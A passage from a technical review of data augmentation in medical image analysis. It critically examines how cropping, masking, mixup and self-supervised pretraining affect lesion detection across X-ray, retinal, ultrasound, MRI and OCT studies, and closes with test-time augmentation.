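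The 95% confidence intervals are about one point or less either way, so most of the differences are too large to come from the choice of test tasks. But the intervals don't cover variation between training runs, and the experiments used a single random seed. The paper says that only the augmentation strategy changed, which suggests that the three methods replaced the baseline's crops and flips instead of adding to them. If so, some of the drop in performance could come from removing those transformations. The comparison also can't show whether cropping helps or hurts, because it doesn't include a version of the baseline without crops.

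The way disease spreads through an image may explain part of the difference between the datasets. In a slide of breast tissue, abnormal cells can fill much of the field, and any quarter of the image may show enough of them for a diagnosis. Suppose an image contains *n* small signs of disease in independent random places, any one of which is enough. A quarter-size crop misses all of them with probability

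$$q = 0.75^n$$

and the best prediction for a normal-looking image, with half the patients diseased, follows from *q*/(1 + *q*).

| Signs of disease | Crops that miss all of them | Best prediction for a normal-looking image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.003 |

Real signs of disease tend to cluster, so the risk falls more slowly than this. Still, a single nodule is far easier to lose than a change throughout the tissue. CutMix labels also make more sense for widespread disease, because a quarter of such an image contains about a quarter of the abnormal tissue.

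Pap smears and skin lesions do not fit this explanation as well. The cell or lesion often fills a large part of the picture, so a mask seldom hides all of it. Diagnosis often depends on features of the whole object, such as the size of the nucleus relative to the cell or the outline of a mole, and a patch or an overlaid second image can spoil these features without hiding the object. On Pap smears, mixup did the most damage of the three methods, although it removes no region.

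## Pretraining without labels

Hospitals store far more scans than experts can label. Self-supervised pretraining uses the unlabelled ones to teach a network general image features, and the developer then trains it further on a smaller labelled set. In a common version, a program makes two altered copies of each scan, called views. Training pushes the network to give both views the same representation, the list of numbers it computes to describe an image.

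The choice of alterations matters more here than in ordinary training because the alterations, rather than labels, define the task. The network learns to ignore whatever differs between the two views. If they differ in brightness, it learns to ignore brightness. If they often differ in whether they contain a lesion, it may learn to ignore lesions. Wei and Yuan (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning*, call this problem spurious invariance.

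### The loss for a pair of views

SimSiam is one of the simplest methods of this kind. An encoder $f$ and a small network $g$ turn the views $x_1$ and $x_2$ into representations $z_1 = g(f(x_1))$ and $z_2 = g(f(x_2))$. Another small network, the predictor $h$, tries to predict each view's representation from the other's, with $p_1 = h(z_1)$ and $p_2 = h(z_2)$. The loss is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(p_1, \text{sg}(z_2)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(p_2, \text{sg}(z_1)\big), \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

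The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the lowest possible loss is −1. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means the program treats that representation as a fixed target when it adjusts the weights. This helps prevent collapse, where the network gives every image the same representation and so matches every pair perfectly.

Suppose one crop of a chest scan contains a nodule, the other shows only healthy lung, and the representation has two numbers, one for the general look of the chest and one for the nodule. The nodule crop gives (0.8, 0.6) and the healthy crop gives (1, 0). If the predictor returns its input unchanged, both cosines are 0.8 and the loss is −0.8. The first half of the loss pulls the nodule crop towards (1, 0), which weakens the response to the nodule. The second half pulls the healthy crop towards (0.8, 0.6), which adds a response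 to a nodule that is not there. Both changes make diseased and healthy lung harder to tell apart.

A real network can avoid some of this damage. The predictor can drop the nodule number before the comparison, and developers usually discard $g$ and $h$ after pretraining. The encoder may therefore still represent the nodule, although this pair does not train it to do so.

Mismatched pairs are common when lesions are small. If each crop keeps half of the image, a randomly placed, point-like lesion appears in exactly one crop in 50% of pairs and in both crops in 25%.

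Meena and Seelamantula (2026), in *Augmentation Strategy for DINO in Glaucoma Classification*, use a 2020 rule called the InfoMin principle to describe ideal views:

$$\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable carries about another, and $y$ is the diagnosis. The two views should have as little as possible in common, but each must contain as much information about the diagnosis as the whole scan $x$. The crop without the nodule fails the second requirement. However, $y$ is unknown during pretraining, and the same encoder may later be used for several diagnoses. Wei and Yuan therefore doubt that developers can solve the problem by designing better alterations alone.

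### Chest X-rays and the success of strong crops

The results of an early systematic test seem to contradict this argument. In *Exploring Image Augmentations for Siamese Representation Learning with Chest X-Rays*, Van der Sluijs, Bhaskhar and colleagues (2023) pretrained SimSiam networks on the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR, using 200,000 images for training and validation and another 37,962 for evaluation. They left one view of each image intact and applied either one alteration or two in succession to the other. They then froze the encoder and trained a single-layer classifier on its features (linear probing). The table shows AUROC averaged over seven findings and the label "no finding".

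| Alteration of one view | Without a crop | With a random crop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.668 | 0.745 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.694 | 0.760 |
| Edge filter | 0.685 | 0.755 |
| Blur | 0.671 | 0.749 |
| Noise | 0.671 | 0.748 |
| Cutout | 0.671 | 0.747 |
| Quarter-turn rotation | 0.668 | 0.745 |

Every combination with a crop did better than every combination without one. For the best pair, crops that kept 20% to 50% of the image worked best if the other view stayed intact. These crops kept 35% of the image on average, so they would miss a point-like lesion about 65% of the time. When the program altered both views, milder crops that kept 30% to 90% worked better.

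The very weak baseline partly explains this result. If both views are the same intact scan, $z_1$ equals $z_2$ for any encoder, and the loss reaches −1 as soon as the predictor copies its input, so the encoder has almost nothing to learn. Cropping gives it a real task, relating a part of the chest to the whole. The rise from 0.668 therefore shows that having a task helps, but it is little evidence of how much losing lesions hurts. The preference for strong crops over mild ones is more relevant, but the paper reports only the preferred ranges, without the underlying scores.

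Many of the findings, such as fluid around the lungs, fluid within them and an enlarged heart, also cover a large part of the chest, so many crops still show part of them. With cropping alone, AUROC rose from 0.724 to 0.824 for fluid around the lungs, but it also rose from 0.542 to 0.609 for rib fractures, which are small. In a separate test on Vietnamese X-rays, three networks pretrained with crops scored 0.651 to 0.661 for nodules and masses, and three pretrained without crops scored 0.569 to 0.592. The extent of disease therefore can't explain the whole benefit. The scores for fractures, nodules and masses are low, though, and the researchers had shrunk all images to 224 by 224 pixels, which may have removed the smallest lesions before any cropping.

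The labelled training that follows pretraining probably matters too. Van der Sluijs and colleagues trained their classifiers on unaltered images, so no crop that had lost its lesion was wrongly labelled "diseased". The classifier could use any trace of disease that the encoder kept. When they also adjusted the encoder during this step, AUROC rose from 0.760 to 0.810.

A lesion can help a network match views of a scan even when cropping removes it from some of them. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR pull views of the same scan together and push views of different scans apart. Suppose 5% of patients have a nodule and half of the crops of their scans keep it. If one view shows a nodule, another view of that scan has a 50% chance of showing it, while a view of a random patient has only a 2.5% chance of showing one. A nodule in both views is therefore evidence that they come from the same scan.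 This explanation doesn't directly apply to SimSiam, which only compares views of the same scan. The same alterations worked with SimCLR (0.779) and MoCo (0.785), which both compare different scans.

The advantage of cropping was less consistent when van der Sluijs and colleagues pretrained on CheXpert, a Californian dataset. A crop with brightness and contrast changes again scored highest, at 0.736, tied with a crop and noise. But an edge filter followed by a crop scored only 0.638, below several combinations without cropping.

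### Weaker alterations for retinal photographs and polyps

Later studies found that milder alterations than usual can work better. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Contrastive Learning for Retinal Imaging via Adjusted Augmentation Scales*, used a method called DINO to pretrain on 1.4 million retinal images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. DINO trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones.

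In the strong setting, small crops kept 5% to 40% of the image and large ones 40% to 100%. The weak setting raised these ranges to 20% to 50% and 50% to 100%, and halved the strength of the brightness and contrast changes. A third version added blur, noise and uneven illumination to the weak setting. The researchers then trained each network on six labelled datasets and measured AUROC.

| Dataset | Task | Strong | Weak | Weak with blur, noise and uneven light |
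|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESSIDOR-2 | diabetic retinopathy | 0.838 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| APTOS2019 | diabetic retinopathy | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.924 |
| IDRiD | diabetic retinopathy | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.726 |
| PAPILA | glaucoma | 0.791 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| JSIEC | 39 conditions | 0.960 | 0.977 | 0.968 |
| Retina | four classes | 0.781 | 0.807 | 0.814 |

The weak setting beat the strong one on five datasets and tied on the sixth. When the researchers trained on one retinopathy dataset and tested on another, the weak setting did better in four of six comparisons, but the differences were at most 0.018 and within the variation between runs.

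The retinal and chest studies label crop sizes differently, so their results conflict less than the words "strong" and "weak" suggest. The small crops in the weak retinal setting kept 20% to 50% of the image, the same range that van der Sluijs and colleagues called strong. The results of both studies support crops of that size, and those of the retinal study suggest that crops down to 5% may be too small.

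The reason may be something other than lost lesions, however. Cheng and colleagues point out that retinal images all look alike, so strong alterations can make two views of one eye differ as much as views of two different eyes, leaving the network no clear way to match them. They measured these differences and found that weak alterations better separated same-eye pairs from different-eye pairs. Because they varied crop size and the strength of the colour changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered.

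Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo (2025), in *Stronger is not better*, studied segmentation of polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel. They split 1,000 images into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They pretrained with SimCLR, using either its standard augmentations (crops, colour changes and blur) or only resizing, rotation and horizontal flips, and then trained a U-Net to outline the polyps. Their main score was IoU, the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area the two cover.

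| Images per batch | Starting weights | SimCLR's alterations | Basic alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | random | 0.693 | 0.726 |
| 16 | random | 0.731 | 0.757 |
| 32 | random | 0.756 | 0.776 |
| 64 | from ImageNet | 0.819 | 0.820 |

The basic alterations scored higher each time, but their lead shrank from 3.3 points to 0.1. SimCLR compares each view with the others in its batch, so it does worse with small batches. The last row changes both the batch size and the starting weights, so the near tie is hard to interpret. The paper reports no repeated runs and no network without pretraining, so the results don't show whether either version of pretraining helped.

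Polyps often fill much of the frame, so erasure is not an obvious explanation here. Segmentation also needs information about position and edges. Matching crops from different places makes the network less likely to record position, and blur makes it less likely to rely on sharp edges.

### Which network should see the optic disc

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and its main signs in a retinal photograph are in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A small crop from elsewhere in the retina contains little evidence of the disease. Meena and Seelamantula tested whether this is a problem for DINO. They took 100 photographs from each of two datasets and cut a close-up of the disc and a crop without it from each photograph. They measured the cosine similarity between representations from RETFound-DINOv2, a network pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images.

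The disc close-ups were more similar to the crops without a disc (0.58 and 0.56 on the two datasets) than to the full photographs (0.14 and 0.09). The researchers conclude that DINO had learned to match low-level texture and suppress the anatomy that matters. Magnification could also contribute to the similarity between the crops, because both kinds are close-ups, unlike the full photographs.

Their alternative gives the teacher two close-ups of the disc, with the blood vessels digitally removed, and gives the student three wider crops of different sizes, all containing the disc. They pretrained on 81,000 images, then trained linear classifiers on either about 1,200 labelled images from REFUGE or 78,000 from AIROGS. The table shows the average AUROC over seven test datasets.

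| Crops during pretraining | REFUGE labels | AIROGS labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DINO | 0.788 | 0.780 |
| Standard DINO, but every small crop contains the disc | 0.772 | 0.809 |
| Teacher sees full images, student sees disc close-ups | 0.741 | 0.749 |
| Teacher sees disc close-ups, student sees wider crops | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| The same, with vessels removed from the close-ups | 0.818 | 0.836 |

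Keeping the disc in every small crop raised the average with AIROGS labels but lowered it with REFUGE labels. Which crops went to the teacher and which to the student made a larger difference. When the teacher receives a close-up of the disc, the student has to match the teacher's output by extracting the disc's features from a wider view. When the student receives the close-up instead, it has to predict features of the surrounding retina from the disc alone. The first task is closer to diagnosis, where the network receives a whole photograph and has to find the relevant part.

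With either set of labels, the new scheme beat standard DINO on six of the seven datasets. Three of them overlap with the pretraining images, though the pretraining used no diagnoses. The method depends on separate models to locate the disc and the vessels. It suits glaucoma because the signs are in a known place. A disease whose lesions can appear anywhere in the retina would need a different way to choose the crops.

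### Keeping the abnormality in both views

The simplest remedy is to crop less. In *Learning Better Contrastive View from Radiologist's Gaze*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model on 5,778 knee X-rays, then tested how accurately it graded osteoarthritis on a five-point scale. In their example, the narrowed joint space covers about 4% of the image. Accuracy peaked when they enlarged images by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2 before cropping them back to their original size, which keeps at least 69% of the area. The usual factor for photographs is 2, which keeps 25%. Masks wider than 64 pixels, on images 224 pixels wide, also lowered accuracy.

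Wang and colleagues then used radiologists' eye movements to choose views. They recorded where radiologists looked on 354 knee X-rays and trained a U-Net to predict those areas on new images. The program discarded crops that cut off too much of the predicted area and masks that covered too much of it. A third operation, the focus mask, hid the 80% of the image where the U-Net predicted radiologists would look least. The table shows linear-probing accuracy on 1,656 test images after pretraining with BYOL, a method similar to SimSiam.

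| Views | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard alterations | 55.3% |
| Milder crops and masks, chosen by search | 58.9% |
| Gaze-checked masks | 55.9% |
| Gaze-checked crops | 56.9% |
| Focus mask | 58.8% |
| All three gaze methods | 59.7% |

Gaze-checked crops alone gained 1.6 points, while the focus mask gained 3.5. Much of the benefit may therefore come from hiding irrelevant areas, not only from preventing erasure. The full gaze method beat the milder settings by just 0.7 points, or about 12 test images. The researchers chose those settings by their accuracy on the same test images, which slightly inflates their scores. Even so, a developer without an eye tracker could get most of the gain by weakening the crops.

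A simpler kind of guidance only keeps crops away from empty background. In *MedDChest*, Soliman, Osman and colleagues (2025) find the smallest rectangle that contains all pixels brighter than a near-black threshold and choose crop positions within it. They pretrained on more than 1.2 million images, mostly of the chest, but did not compare these crops with ordinary ones. A crop can still show only healthy lung when the patient has a tumour elsewhere.

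Other methods use known or detected lesions to choose crops. *Lesion-based Contrastive Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images* (2021) uses a lesion detector to choose patches, then randomly shifts each patch while keeping it over the lesion. *Abnormality-Driven Representation Learning for Radiology Imaging* (2024) pairs a crop centred on a lesion with the full CT slice. These methods need lesion annotations, at least to train the detector, so they lose part of the advantage of pretraining without labels.

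Even a lesion that appears in both views may have little influence on training. *Lesion Detection in CT with Frozen Self-Distilled Features* (2026) points out that a lesion a few patches wide contributes no more to the usual loss than the tissue around it. Its method therefore centres most crops on a lesion pixel and changes the training targets to emphasise lesions.

### Loosening the match between views

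Some pretraining methods use a coarse label, normal or abnormal, and train the model to produce similar representations for all images that share it. A healthy crop from an abnormal image is then wrongly matched with crops that show disease. *Semi-weakly Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning for Retinal Fundus Images* (2021) avoids this by giving each patch its own lesion score. About 29% of its 493,470 patches scored high enough to count as abnormal.

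Yap and Ng (2024), in *Coarse-to-fine visual representation learning for medical images via class activation maps*, replace the second view with a heatmap. They train a classifier to separate normal from abnormal images and use it to mark the areas that suggest disease. They then cut each image into four quarters and a centre crop, and train a new network to match each crop with the same part of the heatmap. A healthy quarter of a diseased eye should therefore match a mostly empty part of the heatmap. However, the heatmap will also leave out any lesions that the classifier misses.

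When Yap and Ng varied the cropping, accuracy in grading diabetic eye disease was 48.5% with random crops, 52.1% with no cropping and 55.0% with the five fixed crops. This ranking fits the argument that random crops can erase signs of disease. But the test set had only 103 images, so the gap between random and fixed crops is about seven images. Scores for segmenting retinal lesions hardly changed (66.3%, 66.7% and 66.3%).

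Wei and Yuan keep ordinary pairs of views but relax the requirement that they match. Their network gives each number in a representation a mean μ and a variance σ², which expresses how uncertain that number is. For each number, the main part of the loss is

$$\frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{4}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\right)$$

If both variances rise from 1 to 4, the same difference between the means adds a quarter as much to the loss. In principle, the network could match the general anatomy closely between crops while letting a number that responds to lesions differ. A separate term in the loss stops the network from making every variance huge.

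To test this, Wei and Yuan pretrained models on CT scans with increasingly strong alterations and then used them to segment abdominal organs. The Dice score of ordinary pretraining fell from 81.07% to 80.75% and then 80.65%, while their method's score rose from 83.02% to 83.20% and then 83.27%. The decline for ordinary pretraining is only 0.4 points on six validation scans, and segmenting healthy organs is a poor test of whether lesions survive pretraining. With the mildest alterations, their method also raised Dice for brain tumours from 75.98% to 78.95% and accuracy in classifying COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs from 88.96% to 92.19%. These tasks involve disease, but the researchers did not vary the strength of the alterations for them, so the gains could come from a loss that is better in general rather than from preserving lesions that cropping or masking had hidden.

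## What controlled comparisons have measured

To measure how much an alteration that could make a label wrong harms a trained network's performance, researchers train the same network on the same scans with and without the alteration, then compare the scores on other patients. They also need to repeat the training, because two runs that differ only in their random starting point can score quite differently.

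### Fourteen ultrasound tasks

In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images*, Adam Tupper and Christian Gagné of Université Laval tested transformations on seven classification and seven segmentation tasks from 10 public datasets, covering 11 regions of the body. They had found 165 earlier studies that trained networks on these datasets, 85 of which used no augmentation.

The researchers tested 14 transformations one at a time, ten of them general-purpose and four designed for ultrasound. For each task, they first ran 100 trials without augmentation to tune the training settings, which gave them a strong baseline. They then trained 30 networks with each transformation and 30 without any, about 6,300 across all tasks. When training used a transformation, each image had a 50% chance of being altered.

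The metric for classification was mean average precision. For each class, images are ranked by the network's score for that class. Average precision is calculated by taking, at each true member of the class, the share of images down to that point that are true members, then averaging those shares. Mean average precision is the mean over all classes, and it equals 1 when every class is ranked perfectly. The table gives the average change relative to no augmentation, in mean average precision for classification and in Dice for segmentation.

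| Transformation | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, up to 30° | +5.5% | −0.2% |
| Zoom, up to 10% | +5.5% | −0.2% |
| Random crop | +5.4% | +0.5% |
| Speckle reduction (ultrasound) | +4.1% | −0.8% |
| Translation | +3.7% | +0.4% |
| Gaussian noise | +3.4% | −5.0% |
| Brightness | +3.1% | +2.0% |
| Depth attenuation (ultrasound) | +3.0% | −1.4% |
| Haze (ultrasound) | +3.0% | −0.3% |
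| Horizontal flip | +1.7% | −0.1% |
| Gamma | +1.5% | −0.2% |
| Shadow (ultrasound) | +1.5% | −0.2% |
| Contrast | +0.2% | −0.2% |
| Vertical flip | −0.4% | −1.1% |

Only zoom and cropping improved all seven classification tasks. One task, naming types of ovarian tumour, accounts for much of the average gain. Rotation raised precision on that task by 22%, from 0.533 to 0.650, while its average gain over the other six was 2.7%. The crops were mild, keeping 224 of 256 pixels in each direction, or 77% of the area, whereas PyTorch's default crop can keep as little as 8%.

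Three of the tasks used the same 735 liver images. Depending on the task, the network had to name the type of mass (malignant, benign or none), outline the liver, or outline the masses.

| Transformation | Naming the mass (precision) | Outlining the liver (Dice) | Outlining the masses (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 | 0.885 | 0.507 |
| Brightness | 0.692 | 0.910 | 0.527 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.648 | 0.910 | 0.302 |
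| Random crop | 0.668 | 0.914 | 0.484 |
| Depth attenuation | 0.672 | 0.856 | 0.467 |
| Vertical flip | 0.628 | 0.896 | 0.464 |

Adding noise improved the liver outlines by 2.8% but cut the score for masses by 40%. Eleven of the 14 transformations helped with the liver. Only brightness helped with the masses, and its gain of 0.020 is just 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The drop in the mass score with noise is more than nine times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance.

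Lesion erasure is a plausible cause, because noise can hide a faint mass that the mask still outlines, while the liver is large enough to stay visible. But the researchers did not check whether the masses remained visible, and noise slightly improved classification of the same masses. Noise also improved the outlines of ovarian tumours by 1.1%. Those tumours were probably easier to see, since their baseline Dice score was 0.86, compared with 0.51 for liver masses.

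The 5% average loss in segmentation with noise comes entirely from the liver masses. On the other six tasks, noise gained 0.9% on average. The networks scored only about 0.30 at outlining parts of the heart and 0.35 at outlining a fetus's head and the mother's pubic joint, and these scores barely changed from one transformation to another. Scores that low and uniform suggest a fault in the training or the scoring, so these two tasks deserve little weight.

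### Random combinations

TrivialAugment, one of the policies that lowered accuracy in the pancreatic cyst study, did well on ultrasound. It applied two randomly chosen transformations in succession to each image, with "no change" among the options. With all 14 transformations in the pool, the networks beat the unaugmented baseline on 11 of the 14 tasks. The exceptions were detecting fatty liver (−5.0%), recognising lung disease (−0.1%) and outlining liver masses (−23%).

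Training on unrealistic ultrasound images, such as an upside-down liver with an artificial band of haze, usually helped. This contradicts the view that unrealistic augmentation policies are unsafe for medical images. The pool of augmentations contained nothing as drastic as solarising, which may be why the result differs from the one for pancreatic cysts.

The researchers also built the pool up gradually, starting with the transformations that had done best on their own. For liver masses, a pool of ten gave a Dice score of 0.508, about the same as no augmentation. Adding random crops lowered the score to 0.495, then depth attenuation lowered it to 0.460, vertical flips to 0.453 and noise to 0.389. On most other tasks the score also rose and then fell as the pool grew, sometimes before the pool included any harmful transformation. The researchers suggest that a larger pool dilutes the most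 useful transformations.

A year earlier, the same researchers had found the opposite with breast ultrasound, where the largest pool did best. Tupper and Gagné (2024), in *Analyzing Data Augmentation for Medical Images*, tested 18 transformations on two datasets, of 780 and 1,875 images. They split the data in half five times and used each half once for training and once for testing, so the ten scores reflect the choice of patients as well as the random starting point. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two transformations per task helped significantly. Rotation raised balanced accuracy by 5.1 to 5.4 points on all three tasks, but the gain was significant after correction on only two.

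Elastic deformation, which applies a wavy warp to the image, lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on the smaller dataset but raised it by 3.6 on the larger one, where the networks also had to tell benign from malignant lesions. Its measured effect can therefore depend on which hospital's images researchers use. TrivialAugment, with all 18 transformations in the pool, gained 6.5 to 10.4 points.

### Fewer labels for chest X-rays

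Augmentation can also reduce the number of labelled scans a developer needs. In *Reducing Labelled Data Requirement for Pneumonia Segmentation using Image Augmentations* (2021), Seth, Lokwani and colleagues trained networks on up to 10,000 chest X-rays to outline pneumonia, then used the outlines to classify each image as positive or negative. They tested on 3,000 X-rays from the same collection and 3,000 others, mostly from hospitals and screening programmes elsewhere. The table shows AUROC.

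| Training | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images, no augmentation | 0.857 | 0.930 |
| 3,000 images, no augmentation | 0.825 | 0.859 |
| 3,000 images, rotation up to 10° | 0.863 | 0.937 |
| 3,000 images, horizontal flips | 0.858 | 0.925 |
| 3,000 images, translation | 0.862 | 0.911 |
| 3,000 images, mixup | 0.857 | 0.904 |
| 3,000 images, gamma | 0.846 | 0.895 |

Seth and colleagues concluded that rotation and mixup each cut the labelled data needed by 70%. Their table supports this for rotation. With mixup, the network matched the full-data baseline on the internal test but fell significantly short of it on the external one, so the claim for mixup depends mainly on the quality of its outlines.

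The saving is also smaller than 70% relative to the smallest unaugmented dataset that would have been enough. Networks trained on 7,000 images without augmentation did as well as those trained on 10,000, and going from 7,000 to 3,000 saves 57%.

Horizontal flips did well here, although they put the heart on the wrong side. This is some evidence against the radiologists' objection to flips in the COVID-19 X-ray study, at least for a label that doesn't specify left or right.

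### MRI scans from other hospitals

A network can do well on new patients from its own hospital and badly on patients from another. Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, measured both kinds of performance on MRI scans, using nnU-Net to outline parts of the heart and the prostate. They trained on 100 heart patients from Dijon and 139 prostate scans, then tested each network on held-out scans from the same source, on those scans with 14 kinds of artificial corruption added, and on scans from other datasets.

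One study compared nnU-Net's usual augmentation with two additions. Mixup blended the masks as well as the images, and Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation added a wave pattern of random frequency to the image. The table shows Dice scores.

| Training | Heart, same source | Heart, corrupted | Heart, external | Prostate, same source | Prostate, corrupted | Prostate, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
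| No augmentation | 0.891 | 0.755 | – | 0.789 | 0.705 | – |
| Usual | 0.925 | 0.801 | 0.870 | 0.825 | 0.730 | 0.705 |
| Usual and mixup | 0.924 | 0.842 | 0.880 | 0.832 | 0.758 | 0.737 |
| Usual and waves | 0.920 | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.718 |
| Usual and both | 0.921 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.829 | 0.770 | 0.732 |

On heart scans from the same source as the training data, mixup appears useless and the waves appear slightly harmful. But both made the network more reliable on corrupted and external scans, so a developer who tested only on Dijon patients would have left out two useful additions.

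Mixup had much less effect without the usual augmentation. It raised the score on corrupted heart scans from 0.755 to 0.760 and lowered it on corrupted prostate scans from 0.705 to 0.696. The value of a transformation can therefore depend on which others are used with it.

The networks outlined normal anatomy that fills a fair part of the image, so these results don't show whether mixup hides faint lesions. The corruptions and the usual augmentation also both include rotation, scaling and smoothing, so every augmented network had trained on changes similar to some of those in the corrupted test.

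### Retinal lesions in three dimensions

Sundberg, Zhao and Nasseri (2026), in *Automated 2D and 3D Segmentation of AMD and DME Lesions in OCT*, studied small lesions in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to make cross-sections of the retina. The lesions were detachments of a retinal layer in age-related macular degeneration (AMD) and pockets of fluid in diabetic macular edema (DME). The researchers built a 2D and a 3D model for each disease, using 62 scan volumes for AMD and 42 for DME.

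The researchers adopted a change only if it improved both the Dice score and the correlation between predicted and true lesion size. The usual augmentation for the 2D models consisted of flips, rotation, brightness and contrast changes, noise, elastic deformation, and coarse dropout, which blanks out patches of the image as Cutout does.

The 2D degeneration model performed worse when trained without patch dropout. Precision, recall and Dice for small lesions all fell, even though small lesions are the easiest for a patch to hide. If the difference was more than chance, the benefit of the patches evidently outweighed any harm from hidden lesions here.

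Reducing the augmentation to flips and rotation had a different effect on each model:

- The 2D degeneration model never reached the minimum score for saving a version.
- For 2D edema, Dice on a selection of slices rose from 0.7730 to 0.7757, but on full volumes it fell from 0.8243 to 0.8183 at best.
- For 3D degeneration, Dice rose from 0.7379 to 0.7589, but the correlation with true lesion volume fell from 0.968 to 0.959.
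- For 3D edema, Dice rose from 0.8024 to 0.8124 and the correlations improved as well, so the researchers adopted the change.

These scores are for groups of networks whose predictions the researchers averaged. In most cases, only one network in the group had the reduced augmentation.

They also tried wider changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness, sized to match a measured gap between their scans and those of an outside clinic. They rejected these changes for all four models because the changes did not pass the same test on their own scans. But the changes were meant to help on the outside clinic's scans, which had no lesion outlines to score against. The MRI results show that a change can have no effect on scans from the original site and still help on scans from other sites, so this rejection may have been a mistake.

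Chance could explain many of the smaller differences. When the researchers retrained one 3D model with identical settings, its Dice score ranged from 0.42 to 0.62. The validation sets had only 13 and 9 volumes, and the researchers reused them to choose between versions, with no separate test set.

### Cyclic shifts

Ayomide Adeyemi Abe and Mpumelelo Nyathi proposed *SULBA* as a default so that developers wouldn't have to search for a good recipe. It slides the image along one axis by a random distance, and whatever is pushed off one edge reappears at the opposite edge. The shift needs no interpolation, so it avoids the loss of contrast that rotation causes in tiny specks.

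A shift can still cut a lesion in two and leave the pieces at opposite edges. If the lesion is *w* pixels wide along the shifted axis and the image is *D* pixels wide, a random shift does this with probability

$$\frac{w-1}{D-1}$$

For a lesion 22 pixels across in an image 224 pixels across, that is 9.4%. The label "tumour present" still fits, but the shape and number of lesions are wrong.

Abe and Nyathi compared it with 16 other augmentations on 27 datasets and 10 network designs. They ranked the methods by the sum of several measures, such as accuracy, sensitivity and AUROC, so a gain of five "score points" is not a gain of five points in accuracy. The average percentage improvements over no augmentation are easier to interpret.

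| Task | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 2D classification | +1.3% | +1.3% |
| 3D classification | +6.5% | +6.8% |
| 2D segmentation | +1.6% | +1.2% |
| 3D segmentation | +4.3% | +4.9% |

Cyclic shifts ranked first in every group. In 2D classification, rotation was next best, with gains of about 0.6%. The 3D segmentation gains could be zero, since their 95% intervals extend about six points either way. The researchers checked three random seeds on one dataset, then used a single seed for everything else.

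Abe and Nyathi's test of generalisation is weaker than it looks. They trained their networks on PneumoniaMNIST and tested them on what they describe as an independent set of chest X-rays. PneumoniaMNIST is a reduced version of children's X-rays that Kermany and colleagues published in 2018, and Abe and Nyathi cite the same publication for the second set. The networks may therefore have been tested on larger copies of their own training images.

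Always flipping 3D organ scans lowered the summed score by 66 points, one of the worst results in the comparison. The dataset's labels distinguish left from right kidneys, so this may be the problem that led TotalSegmentator's developers to remove mirroring.

### Altering the image at prediction time

Test-time augmentation leaves the training alone. The program makes several altered copies of the image to be diagnosed, runs the trained network on each and averages the predictions. If each copy's prediction has the same systematic error *b* and an independent random error with variance σ², the expected squared error of the average over *N* copies is

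$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

More copies reduce the random part only. If the alterations themselves push the predictions in the wrong direction, averaging cannot repair that.

In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) tested this with four models on three sets of small images. The alterations were flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops that kept at least 80% of the image, changes in brightness and contrast, and blur. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy when the program averaged over 50 copies.

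| Images | Linear model | Simple network | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | −5.3 | −0.6 | −28.6 | −31.6 |
| Skin lesions | −0.5 | −0.1 | −2.4 | +1.6 |
| Blood cells | −7.7 | −8.8 | −14.8 | −10.0 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases. But Medeiros had trained the models without augmentation, so the altered copies differed from the training images. The images were also only 28 by 28 pixels, and at that size a small rotation changes a large share of the pixel values.

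Lesion erasure probably doesn't explain the largest drops. The task was to classify the type of tissue, which usually fills the picture, so a crop that keeps 80% of the picture can't remove the evidence. Medeiros blames batch normalisation, which both convolutional networks use to rescale internal signals by averages recorded during training. Altered images shift those averages. Recomputing them on altered images reduced ResNet-18's accuracy loss on blood cells to 1.3 points with ten copies, but increased its loss on bowel tissue. The linear model and the simple network also lost accuracy on blood cells, so batch normalisation can't be the whole cause.

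Replacing the original image with a single altered copy caused the largest loss, up to 43 points. Adding more copies recovered part of the loss, as the formula predicts when both kinds of error are present. When Medeiros kept the original image in the average alongside one altered copy, the small network's loss on bowel tissue fell from 37.0 points to 8.6.

The evidence at higher resolution is limited but more favourable. Sundberg and colleagues averaged predictions over flipped copies of OCT scans at their native resolution. In the 3D edema model, adding a flip along the depth of the scan volume to the usual horizontal flip raised Dice from 0.7981 to 0.8024. In the 2D degeneration model, adding a vertical flip lowered Dice from 0.8253 to 0.8215. Both changes are small, and the researchers did not report results for unflipped images alone.

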